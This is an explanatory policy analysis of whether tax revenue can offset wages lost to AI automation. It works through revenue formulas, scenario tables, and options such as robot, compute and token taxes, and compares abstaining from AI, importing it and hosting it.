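# Hosting AI and taxing automation gains: can domestic tax revenue pay for replaced labour?

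## The decision and the taxes it involves

Labour replacement means AI or machines doing work that employers previously paid people to do, whether or not those people find other jobs. It affects public finances because governments in rich countries depend heavily on taxing wages. Income tax falls mostly on pay, and payroll taxes, which fund pensions, health care and similar benefits through contributions from employers and workers, fall only on pay. In the United States, taxes on labour bring in about two-thirds of federal revenue according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a brief from the research organisation RAND, and about three-quarters according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026). When a company replaces a worker with an AI system, the government stops collecting tax on that wage, and the worker may turn to the state for support.

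Governments could replace the lost tax revenue by taxing robots, AI chips or AI use, by raising taxes on profits or consumption, or by taking public stakes in AI companies. They could also try to limit the loss by restricting AI, or to recover it by attracting data centres and AI companies.

### One replaced job

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* gives the example of a worker paid $100,000 a year. The government collects income tax on that salary, a payroll contribution from the employer and a social security payment from the employee. If an AI system produces the same value, the only tax the government collects immediately is on the company's profit after deductions.

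How much the government loses depends on where the saving goes. Suppose taxes take $30,000 of the $100,000 wage, the AI system costs $20,000 a year, and the tax on profits is 21%, the US federal rate. If the company keeps the $80,000 it saves, it owes $16,800 in extra profit tax, a little more than half of what the wage yielded. If its competitors buy the same system and they all cut their prices, customers get the $80,000 and there is no extra profit to tax, so the government recovers something only when customers spend the money on other things. A foreign supplier without rivals might instead charge $90,000 for the system. The employer's profit would then rise by only $10,000, yielding $2,100 in tax, and the $90,000 would go abroad. Economists would call this income leakage, meaning that payments for AI leave the country, so the home government does not tax them and nobody spends them there.

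*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), also for RAND, models both monopoly pricing and AI that is available at cost. Under monopoly pricing, most lost wages become business profit, and the United States would have to roughly double its corporate tax rates to match its rates on labour. If AI is cheap and widely available, falling prices and thin margins could shrink corporate tax receipts too.

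The worker's next job matters as much as the price of the AI. Someone who soon finds similar work pays about the same tax as before. Someone who takes a lower-paid job pays less. Someone who finds no work pays little and may need transition support, such as unemployment pay, wage insurance (a temporary top-up for people who accept lower pay) or retraining.

The case against new taxes rests largely on the expectation that displaced workers will find new jobs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the tax base would erode only if the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, fell dramatically for many years. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls this highly unlikely because displaced workers seldom leave the labour market for good. That argument is reasonable about jobs but weaker about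 pay, since people can return to work at lower wages, and the labour share can fall while employment stays steady.

### Why wages bear more tax than profits

A tax base is the income, spending, property or activity that a government taxes. Labour replacement moves income from wages to the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of companies and other assets. The government loses revenue if the effective tax rate on capital income is lower than the rate on wages. An effective rate is the tax someone actually pays as a share of income or cost, after deductions and reliefs, and it can be far below the statutory rate. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from Vanderbilt University, cites effective federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet and 2.4% for Microsoft, against a statutory rate of 21%.

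Most countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, tax labour income significantly more heavily than capital income, according to *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues. Payroll taxes account for part of the gap, because they apply only to wages. Wage taxes are also easy to collect, because employers withhold them before paying workers and few workers will move abroad to escape them. Profits are easier to move abroad. The Oxford economist Kasy (2025) points out in *Taxation and AI* that a multinational can set fictitious prices for data and algorithms to shift its profits to the country with the lowest rate, and that governments then compete by cutting their rates.

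Shareholders also have tax advantages. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel explain in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (2026) that investors in the United States owe no tax on a rise in share price until they sell, and then pay a lower rate than on earned income. If an investor dies still holding the shares, nobody pays income tax on the gain.

Analysts disagree about whether the tax code also favours machines over workers. Wamhoff and colleagues compare a company that borrows to buy a $500,000 machine, repaying the loan over ten years, with one that pays an employee $500,000 over the same period. The first company can deduct the whole price in the first year, while the second deducts the pay year by year. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, replies that companies already deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so an immediate deduction for equipment treats equipment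 and wages equally. Much of the advantage in the example comes from the loan, which lets the company deduct money it has not yet spent. A company that paid cash would spend and deduct at the same time, as it does with wages.

Anyone choosing a tax also has to know its incidence, meaning who ends up poorer because of it, which can differ from who hands over the money. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a sales tax, which the law charges to the buyer but the seller sends to the government. AI companies could likewise pass a levy on to their customers through higher prices.

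Some profits can be taxed with less risk of discouraging investment than others. The normal return is the minimum profit that makes an investment worthwhile, and economic rent is any profit above it. Suppose investors will build a data centre only if it earns at least $8 million a year, and they expect it to earn $20 million. They will still build it if a tax takes some or all of the extra $12 million, but not if it cuts into the $8 million. Korinek and Lockwood list unimproved land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits as likely sources of rent in an AI economy. They also concede that telling rent from the normal return is hard in practice.

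### Abstaining, importing and hosting

A jurisdiction can abstain, which means restricting the use or building of AI on its territory. It can let its companies and residents use AI bought from abroad. Or it can host AI, which may mean having the data centres, the companies that earn the profits, or both.

Abstaining keeps wages in the tax base only as long as foreign competitors with AI do not take customers from domestic firms. In a related argument about the United States, ITIF (2026) says that a tax on computing power would send investment elsewhere without slowing AI worldwide, and companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico.

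Importing AI lets domestic firms share the productivity gain, but the supplier's profit arises abroad. Leicht argues in *AI, Jobs, and the Rest of the World* that most middle powers are more exposed to job disruption than the United States, have less regulatory leverage and cannot expect an influx of tax revenue from AI. Hosting a leading AI company may not be realistic for them. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he expects that most countries will never have frontier AI, and in an interview with Reed he estimated that a group of allied democracies would have to spend about $500 billion over four years to build it jointly.

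A data centre is much easier to attract, but the profits may not come with it. A country can normally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a presence substantial enough to count under tax treaties. In a Danish case summarised by VATupdate (2020), a Danish company owned and ran a data centre under a hosting agreement with a foreign company in the same group. The Danish Tax Board ruled that the data centre gave the foreign company no permanent establishment in Denmark. One reason, according to the accounting firm EY (2020), was that the Danish company had done no sales or marketing. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that even where a server creates a taxable presence, the profit a country can attribute to it may be modest if the server plays only an auxiliary role.

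A government that hosts AI companies can tax their profits once they have any. The United States hosts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but Ramzanali notes that none of them pays federal corporate income tax, because none is profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits, partly from AI infrastructure, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

### What the tax is for

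Governments may tax automation to raise revenue, slow the replacement of workers, or give the public an ownership stake in AI, but a single tax seldom does all three well.

Raising revenue and slowing AI are the goals that conflict most directly. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, an analysis for the Tax Policy Center, explain that a tax which sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base, while a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. Under a hypothetical 10% tax on $100 billion of AI spending, if companies cut that spending by 5%, the government would collect $9.5 billion and few jobs would be safer. If they cut it by 80%, the government would collect $2 billion and have less money for the people who still lose their jobs.

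Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued in an August 2026 essay quoted by Fortune (2026) for a tax that would slow the move away from human labour "a little" and raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net.

The economist and Nobel laureate Simon Johnson puts more weight on delay and has called a compute tax, a tax on the processing power that trains or runs AI, a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, agrees that it would slow automation but objects that the loss of output would be very large. In a policy framework from June 2026, the AI company Anthropic (2026) supports managing the speed of displacement more directly, through rules and incentives, if unemployment approaches 10%, provided they apply to every firm, since a company that slows down alone loses its market to the others.

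Gordon and Patel note that a tax on true windfall profits does not reduce the investment behind them, so it can raise revenue without discouraging AI use. By the same reasoning, it does not protect jobs. They also warn that any significant revenue may be years away.

Giving the public a stake in AI firms requires another kind of tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose in *Sharing the Algorithm* that generative AI firms pay a one-time tax in their own shares, so that the public would gain as the companies gained. But shares produce cash only through dividends or sales, so they are an uncertain way to pay next year's unemployment benefits. A one-time levy on developers also does little to change an employer's choice between a worker and a machine.

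### The designs, their backers and their critics

Ramzanali's October 2026 catalogue sorts 34 taxes into six families and recommends none above the others. Operators, owners, investors and cloud providers pay the ten taxes on data centres' electricity, water, property or receipts. Data centre operators and chip traders pay the two on chips and other computer equipment, and model makers, platforms and data brokers pay the three on data. Another ten apply to AI companies and their products. They include a windfall profits tax, public ownership and a token tax, which charges for AI use per token (the unit of text a model processes) or as a share of the price. Employers pay the four automation taxes, which include a layoff tax and a robot tax. The robot tax either charges for equipment or software that replaces workers or withdraws a tax relief for it. The last five are reforms that reach well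 beyond AI. They include higher taxes on corporate income, capital gains and wealth, and a value-added tax, which sellers collect at each stage of production while businesses reclaim the tax on their inputs.

Most US political backing for these taxes comes from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax, paid in shares, to seed a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the budget or directly to residents). Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a fee on the electricity that large data centres use. Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) want to remove data centres' investment incentives. A House bill would tax tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Virginia has gone furthest, with what Faivre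 and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centre electricity use. In Britain, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wants a charge on self-driving vehicles now, before they displace many of England's roughly 417,000 taxi and private-hire drivers (Andersen, 2026, *Bör AI beskattas när den ersätter människor?*).

The AI company OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and possibly new taxes on automated labour. Anthropic, another AI company, lists taxes on tokens, computing power or revenue as possible responses to severe disruption, but says it is not ready to advocate any of them. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Gates's proposal.

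Free-market economists oppose taxes that single out AI, though many of them accept other ways of raising the money. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that a tax on chips, power or data centres raises costs for every business that uses AI, and that these costs add up in the prices of ordinary goods. The Tax Foundation favours a shift towards consumption taxes whatever effect AI has. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, doubts that anyone can define one robot or one token well enough to tax it. He argued for existing taxes in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026): "You still have income, you still have consumption. You can tax them." Bearer-Friend replied in the same article that the corporate income tax is too broken to rely on because it already fails to reach large multinationals.

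Korinek and Lockwood take a middle position. They would tax AI services that consumers buy but, for now, would not tax robots or computing power, because those are productive capital. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which had no role in the analysis.

The order in which a finance ministry makes these decisions matters because each answer narrows the next. The ministry first needs to estimate how much revenue is at risk, since a small loss may need no new tax. It then chooses whether to abstain from AI, import it or host it. That choice requires a realistic estimate of what a data centre would add, because a country cannot tax chips or profits that are somewhere else. The ministry can then decide whether to tax automation and, if so, whether to do it through equipment and layoffs, computing power and tokens, profits and consumption, or a stake in the companies.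 What it can offer displaced workers depends on how much revenue that choice raises and how soon.

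## Estimating how much revenue is at risk

To estimate the revenue at risk from labour replacement, a finance ministry needs to know how many jobs AI takes over, what those jobs paid, how many of the workers find other work and at what pay, where the employers' savings go, and at what rate those savings are taxed. Published estimates disagree mostly because economists answer these questions differently or skip some of them.

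### The calculation for one group of workers

The yearly loss of tax per replaced job is roughly:

loss = (t × w) − (r × t × v) − (s × k × (w − c))

Here w is the old wage and t is the tax rate on wages. A share r of the workers find new jobs, which pay v on average. The AI system costs c a year, so the employer saves w − c. A share s of that saving stays in the country as profit taxed at the effective rate k.

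Suppose AI replaces one million workers who earn $100,000 each, taxes take 30% of wages, and employers pay a foreign supplier $20,000 a year per job for the AI. Suppose also that 60% of the workers find new jobs at $80,000, that half of the employers' saving becomes domestic profit taxed at 15%, and that competition passes the other half to customers. The government loses $30 billion in tax on the old wages. It recovers $14.4 billion from the new jobs and $6 billion from profits, so the net loss is $9.6 billion a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

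| Assumption changed | Yearly effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| None | $9.6 billion loss |
| Every worker finds a new job at the old pay | $6 billion gain |
| No worker finds a new job | $24 billion loss |
| The whole saving becomes domestic profit | $3.6 billion loss |
| None of the saving becomes domestic profit | $15.6 billion loss |

The estimate depends most on re-employment. If every replaced worker finds equally well-paid work, the government keeps all its wage tax and gains some profit tax as well. The formula leaves out later effects that raise or lower revenue. Customers who pay lower prices spend the savings on other things, some of them taxed, while workers without jobs spend less.

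Support for displaced workers can cost more than the lost tax. *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) includes two benchmarks used by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that models US economic policy. One is $5,500 a year, about what the United States spends per unemployed worker, and the other is $42,400, about what it spends per retiree. For the 400,000 people without work in the example above, support would cost $2.2 billion a year at the lower figure and $17 billion at the higher one.

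### Which jobs go

According to Wenger, AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. Their pay matters because high earners pay a disproportionate share of income tax. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the average federal tax rate in 2022 at 20.6% for all households and 25.9% for the richest fifth.

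Price and Suresh simulated the replacement of all human labour and a transitional case in which AI displaces 10% of the workforce. Their starting point is that 84% of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual income and payroll taxes. That figure overstates how much depends on wages, because people also pay individual income tax on dividends, capital gains and the profits of businesses they own. Wenger's two-thirds share for taxes on labour is a better guide.

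If AI replaced one in ten workers at every pay level and none of them found another job, the federal government would lose about 6.7% of its revenue on the two-thirds measure, or roughly $330 billion a year. On the 84% measure, it would lose 8.4%. The loss would be larger if the best-paid jobs went first, and smaller if workers found other jobs or if the government collected tax on the extra profits.

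### Where the saving goes

Price and Suresh's four scenarios differ in pricing, which is either monopoly or at cost, and in whether displaced workers find new jobs. They found that even if these workers find jobs with similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession. If the workers do not, other businesses also lose sales and pay less tax, because most households pay for their consumption out of wages.

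Price and Suresh find that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double under monopoly pricing, because an employer that saves $80,000 by replacing a $100,000 worker would have to pay 37.5% on that saving to match the $30,000 in tax that the wage yielded. That rate is 1.8 times the current federal rate of 21%.

If AI sells at cost, even a much higher corporate tax rate would raise little. Price and Suresh point out that falling prices could shrink tax receipts even if the country produced as much as before, because governments tax money, not quantities of goods. Public debt would stay the same in dollars.

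### Adding economic growth

AI should also raise total output, and a larger economy yields more tax. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, start from a CBO projection in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later. They then add AI in four ways, each of which speeds up growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

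| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, against the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
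| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

Debt falls in every row, but mostly for reasons unrelated to tax. In the shared-gains scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP. Only 2 points come from extra revenue relative to GDP, and the other 7 come from a larger economy reducing the ratio of existing debt to GDP, after allowing for higher interest rates. Spending grows more slowly because Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages, and because fewer people qualify for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, when incomes rise. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let spending shrink relative to GDP, since it has kept most of the budget roughly stable by that measure for decades.

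Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, is even more sceptical. According to a Reuters story in The News, he expects AI to have a tiny effect on US debt within a decade, because Social Security claims follow average wages. Dynan and colleagues agree that claims follow average wages for people who are just retiring, which is one reason the savings in their projection build up so slowly.

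Debt falls further when inequality rises, because the extra income goes to households that pay an average rate of 25.9% instead of 20.6%. In the scenario with some job losses, projected debt stays the same only because Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up for the lost labour, perhaps by working longer hours or becoming more productive. If they did not, GDP would be lower and debt would fall by less.

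The capital-wins scenario shows how much the tax rate on AI income matters. The boost to economic growth is twice as large, yet debt falls by the same 49% of GDP, because all the extra income goes to capital. If workers and capital owners in the richest fifth shared it, debt would fall by 94% of GDP, ending up below today's level. Most of the difference comes from taxing the income at 15% instead of 25.9%.

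Dynan and colleagues build up the 15% rate as follows:

1. New investments that earn only the normal return bear little tax, about 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings according to the CBO. They use 10% as a rough average.
2. Economic rent and income from existing assets bear more. The corporate tax takes 21%, and capital gains tax takes an effective 9% of what is left, which makes 1 − (0.79 × 0.91), or 28%. The 9% is about a third of the richest fifth's average tax rate, to allow for investors who delay selling their shares or hold them until death.
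3. They assume that half of the income from AI falls into each group, which gives an average of 19%.
4. They lower this to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

The even split in the third step is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. The rate before evasion would be 23.5% if rent and existing assets supplied three-quarters of the income, and 14.5% if they supplied a quarter. An AI industry with a few dominant companies would therefore yield more tax per dollar of capital income than a competitive one, which fits Price and Suresh's result.

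Dynan and colleagues also leave out the tax lost when existing wages turn into capital income, though they count the tax on extra income from growth. They suggest that this loss might be small, because displaced workers might be mostly low-paid and pay income tax at a rate close to the one on capital. Wenger instead expects high-paid workers such as lawyers and software developers to be hit hardest. If Wenger is right, debt would fall by less than 49% of GDP.

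Other projections for the United States also show a revenue gain that shrinks once economists account for AI's effects on workers. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimate that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue in 2030 by as much as $216 billion, or 3.3%, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if the labour share stayed at its 2026 level. The CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, about ten times the $216 billion gain, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

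*How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way, summarises an earlier Yale estimate that AI could reduce the yearly deficit by 1.6% of GDP by 2035. The estimate halved to 0.8% once the Yale economists allowed for people leaving the workforce and for spending on displaced workers. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but that effects specific to AI could reverse more than half of that improvement. These include a shift from wages to capital income, more claims for income support, and longer lives, which would raise spending on pensions and health care. Their results depended far more on the growth rate of GDP than on any other assumption.

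### Testing the case that revenue is safe

ITIF asks only how far the labour share would have to fall before tax revenue dropped at all. Its model starts with revenue of $4.7 trillion and a labour share of 57%. With average economic growth, revenue reaches $4.9 trillion the next year. For revenue to fall instead, the labour share would have to drop to about 52% in that year. To keep revenue below its starting level, the share would have to fall to about 47% in the second year and 21% by the tenth. ITIF considers this close to implausible, because the labour share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

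US GDP in the model's first year of growth is about $29 trillion, so five points of labour share are worth about $1.45 trillion in wages. ITIF assumes wages are taxed at 17%, so the lost revenue is about $250 billion, slightly more than a normal year's growth in receipts.

The 17% rate looks too low. Dynan and colleagues note that payroll taxes add roughly 15% to the cost of employing someone, which leaves little room for income tax. With a rate of 30%, as in the earlier example, revenue would fall after a drop of only about 2.5 points. But ITIF also counts no tax on the capital income that replaces the lost wages, which overstates the loss. If that income is taxed at Dynan and colleagues' 15%, the government loses only the difference between the two rates, and the threshold rises to nearly five points. The two errors roughly cancel out, so ITIF's headline figure is about right for the question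 ITIF asks.

ITIF's comparison with the previous year's revenue is less useful to a finance ministry, though, because governments rely on growth in receipts to pay for more pensioners and higher prices. At ITIF's tax rate, each one-point fall in the labour share would leave the government with about $50 billion a year less than it would otherwise have collected. A five-point fall would cost about $250 billion every year until the labour share recovered, even if total revenue kept rising.

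The result also depends heavily on growth. ITIF assumes GDP keeps growing at its average rate for 2004 to 2024, including inflation. If cheap AI pushed prices down and GDP stopped growing in dollar terms, any fall in the labour share would reduce revenue at once. If AI made the economy grow faster, the labour share could fall further than ITIF calculates before revenue dropped.

### Faster change and less favourable tax systems

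*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three paths for the US economy up to 2030. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI, and unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work (managerial, professional, sales and office work), GDP is 32% higher, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper attaches no probabilities to these scenarios, but typical answers in its survey of 10,980 US adults were close to the substantial one.

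They do not calculate tax revenue, but their figures allow a rough estimate. With a tax rate of 30% on labour income and 15% on capital income, taxes would fall from 24% of GDP to about 21.8% in the extreme scenario. But GDP would be 32% larger, so revenue would still be about a fifth higher than without AI. If capital income were taxed at only 5%, revenue would be about 7% higher. Growth on this scale would outweigh the fall in the labour share, provided the extra income arose in the country and was reported as taxable income.

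Either condition could fail. Korinek and Lockwood's framework for Brookings tests the tax system against a hypothetical case in which AI systems one day run AI companies themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little taxable profit. The estimate for the extreme scenario also relies on an optimistic assumption about workers. In Korinek and colleagues' model, people who move to a new occupation immediately earn its normal wage, whereas in practice many earn less for years. A government would also need to support the unemployed cognitive workers out of the extra revenue.

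The outlook is worse for countries that buy AI from abroad. Ieong and colleagues simulated an average OECD country under six scenarios for the Windfall Trust. Total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat under their most favourable assumptions and 15% lower under the least favourable. Adding relatively modest support for displaced workers raises the worst-case loss to 28%, so the support costs nearly as much as the lost tax.

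Income leakage probably explains much of the gap between these figures and the American ones, since Ieong and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that AI profits go mainly to companies based abroad. They stress that the scenarios are not predictions and provide a simulator where governments can enter their own assumptions.

### What past automation and current job data show

US history gives some support to doubts that AI will damage revenue. Dynan and colleagues report that federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP over the past six decades, while computers and industrial robots spread through the economy. ITIF reports that the labour share stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023.

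Neither fact settles the matter. Congress changed tax rates many times in those decades, so stable revenue may partly reflect its decisions. The labour share is now at the bottom of its historical range. At ITIF's tax rate and today's GDP, the seven-point gap between the top and bottom of that range equals about $350 billion a year in tax revenue.

Studies of individual workers give more reason for concern. Dynan and colleagues cite research on telephone operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switches. A decade later, many were in lower-paid occupations or had stopped working. Another study they cite found that nearly half of the fall in earnings after a job loss comes from technological change, because people without the skills for new jobs in their occupation take worse-paid work elsewhere. Areas that lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained employment,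 but almost entirely because new people took the jobs.

A recovery of this kind can restore an area's tax receipts, but the government may still have to support the people who lost out. A ministry using the formula above should therefore assume that some displaced workers never return to work and others return at lower pay, even if total employment recovers.

Korinek and colleagues describe the effects of AI on the US labour market so far as relatively muted, despite rapid growth in its use. The evidence on starting pay in the most exposed occupations is mixed. They think AI may have only modest effects, or the country may be at the very beginning of a much larger change. Current data cannot distinguish between the two, because the three scenarios in their model hardly diverge until after 2027.

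### Figures that would show the loss beginning

The US Treasury publishes monthly receipts from income tax withheld from pay, payroll taxes and corporate tax. Withheld income tax is the most useful of these for spotting the loss of well-paid jobs, because Social Security tax applies only to earnings up to an annual maximum. A lawyer who moves from a salary far above the maximum to one just above it pays the same Social Security tax but much less income tax.

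However, ordinary fluctuations in these receipts could easily hide the effect of a one-point fall in the labour share, which would cost about $4 billion a month, or roughly 1% of federal revenue. Analysts would need to follow withheld income tax for several quarters and compare it with GDP and earlier forecasts. Comparing receipts with the previous year's would hide the loss behind normal growth, as ITIF's model does.

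Other statistics would help to show the cause of a slowdown in withheld tax. Monthly job figures by occupation would show whether employers are cutting back on lawyers, analysts and software developers in particular. Quarterly figures on the labour share and company profits would show whether savings on wages are becoming profit. If withheld tax slows while GDP and profits keep growing and jobs disappear in those occupations, labour replacement is a likely explanation. If GDP and profits slow too, the cause may be an ordinary recession, or AI may be cheap enough to push down prices, in which case consumer prices should be falling while output holds up.

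Corporate tax receipts are a poor early guide. Gaudette and Moller point out that businesses may reduce their taxable income in the short term by deducting AI spending, so receipts can fall while underlying profits rise. In countries that import most of their AI, quarterly trade statistics on payments to foreign software and cloud companies would show how much of the saving on wages goes abroad.

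## Comparing abstention, imported AI and hosted AI

The main argument against restricting AI to protect wage tax is that the jobs will disappear anyway. A foreign firm that uses AI to do the same work for less takes the domestic firm's customers, and the government then has neither the wages nor the savings from automation to tax. On this view a country should adopt AI, because otherwise it has no gains to tax.

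Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave an example in his interview with Reed. A country makes layoffs difficult and holds unemployment at 5% for another year or two. Its firms use AI badly and lose customers to foreign firms or to new domestic ones that run almost entirely on AI. The established firms then fail at the same time, and unemployment reaches 15%. The percentages are illustrative.

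The argument is strong for work that customers can easily buy from abroad. A call centre that keeps its human staff will lose its contracts to a foreign one that automates. The argument is much weaker for a care home or a driving school, because foreign firms cannot take their customers without setting up in the country, where the government can apply the same restrictions to them.

### One job under each course

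Suppose a job costs an employer 100 a year, of which the government collects 30 in taxes. This is close to the real figure in rich countries, since taxes take about a third of labour costs across the OECD (Wossnig, 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*). Suppose also that an AI system can do the same work for a fee of 40, and that the effective tax rate on profit is 20%.

If the country abstains, the government collects 30 for as long as the job lasts. If employers import the AI, they save 60 and pay 12 of it in profit tax. If the country hosts the data centre, the government collects the same 12, plus perhaps 2 on profit that the supplier reports in the country and 2 in local taxes, for a total of 16. The amounts for the supplier's profit and local taxes are assumptions, and a real data centre may bring in more or less. A displaced worker who finds another job that costs the new employer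 70 pays a further 21 in tax.

| Course | Tax if the worker finds no new job | Tax if the worker finds a job at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain, and the job survives | 30 | 30 |
| Abstain, and a foreign competitor takes the work | 0 | 21 |
| Import AI | 12 | 33 |
| Host AI | 16 | 37 |

If displaced workers find no other work, importing AI raises 12 in tax, while abstaining raises 30 if the job survives. Abstaining therefore raises more on average when the job has more than a 40% chance of surviving. If every displaced worker finds a job paying 70, importing raises 33, which is more than abstaining raises even when the old job is certain to survive.

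Most real cases lie in between. If p is the chance that the job survives and r is the share of displaced workers who find new jobs, abstaining raises more than importing when

p > 12 / (30 − 21r)

When half of the replaced workers find new jobs, abstaining beats importing AI only if the old job has at least a 62% chance of surviving. Once about 86% find work, importing is better even if the old job was certain to survive. Abstaining must clear a higher threshold to beat hosting, with a survival chance of at least 53% when nobody finds new work and 82% when half do.

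Two changes to the assumptions favour abstention. If the government pays 10 a year to support each unemployed worker, the 40% threshold falls to 30%, because each job kept also saves the support payment. Higher taxes on labour have a similar effect. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) puts effective tax rates in the European Union at about 37% for labour and 20% for capital. At those rates the threshold is 32%, and even with full re-employment importing beats abstention by only 37.9 to 37.

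The options also differ in their effect on national income. When an employer imports the AI, 40 of the 100 it used to spend at home goes abroad and 60 stays. National income falls from 100 to 60 if the displaced worker earns nothing, and rises to 130 if the worker finds a new job worth 70. Importing AI makes the country richer than keeping the job if displaced workers' new output is worth more than the fee of 40. If each new job is worth 70, more than about 57% of displaced workers would need to find one.

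### When the saving lowers prices

The figures so far are for an employer that keeps the saving. If competition instead passes all 60 to customers through lower prices, importing yields nothing if the worker stays unemployed and 21 if the worker finds a job paying 70. Hosting adds the supplier's 2 and the local 2 in either case, for totals of 4 and 25.

A sales tax would not fill the gap. Customers who used to spend 100 on the product now spend 40 on it and 60 on other things, so their total spending and the sales tax on it stay the same. The 60 might pay for goods and services that displaced workers go on to produce, which makes new jobs more likely than if the saving went to foreign shareholders. But the tax on those jobs is the 21 already in the total, so adding it again would count it twice.

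Abstaining now yields more revenue than importing at any chance of survival, p. With no re-employment, abstaining yields 30p and importing yields zero. With full re-employment, they yield 21 + 9p and 21 respectively.

Yet the competition that cuts the price also makes the old job harder to keep. If foreign firms can sell the same service for 40, a domestic firm that charges 100 will not last long without trade barriers. The advantage of abstaining therefore exists mainly in services sheltered from foreign competition, where customers continue to pay 60 more than they need to so that the government can keep 30 in tax.

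### Why Leicht expects the United States to keep the tax base

The worked example assumes that much of the gain stays in the country. Leicht doubts this for every country except the United States and expects revenue to shift twice.

It shifts between countries, because the leading AI companies are American. Competition might drive down the price of general AI models, but he expects AI agents, which carry out whole tasks and are more likely to replace workers, to stay distinctive products with high margins. Each developer trains its agents differently, in custom-built practice environments for particular kinds of work. If agents became interchangeable, he thinks the profits would go instead to chipmakers and cloud companies, which are also mostly American.

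Revenue also shifts within each country, from wages to more lightly taxed profits. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that a government loses perhaps half or more of the tax when this happens. In the worked example, an importing country's tax from the job falls by 60%, from 30 to 12.

In the same example, the United States loses tax revenue when AI replaces an American worker, but it can recover the loss by taxing its AI suppliers' profits from abroad. Suppose the supplier spends 10 of its 40 fee on running the AI and keeps 30 as profit. When American AI replaces an American worker, the employer and the supplier together make 90 in extra profit. The government collects 18 in tax on that profit, 12 less than before. Each job that the supplier replaces abroad adds another 30 of profit and 6 of tax, so replacing two foreign workers offsets the tax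 lost on one American worker.

That depends on the United States actually taxing the profits at 20%. At the 7.9% effective rate that Ramzanali cites for Alphabet, nearly ten foreign jobs would be needed to make up for one at home. Most of the profit will probably arise in the United States, as Leicht argues, but Congress would have to change the tax code before much of it reached the Treasury.

Two recent models support the other half of his argument, that countries importing AI will struggle. Bastani and colleagues simulate the European Union after AI takes over a further 5% of private-sector tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks. Output grows by about 12%. If Europeans own the new capital and public services expand along with demand, the government deficit rises by 0.87% of value added, a measure close to GDP. If foreign investors own all the new capital and their home countries tax it,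 the deficit rises by 2.9% of value added. If European governments can tax that capital where firms use it, the increase drops to 0.8%.

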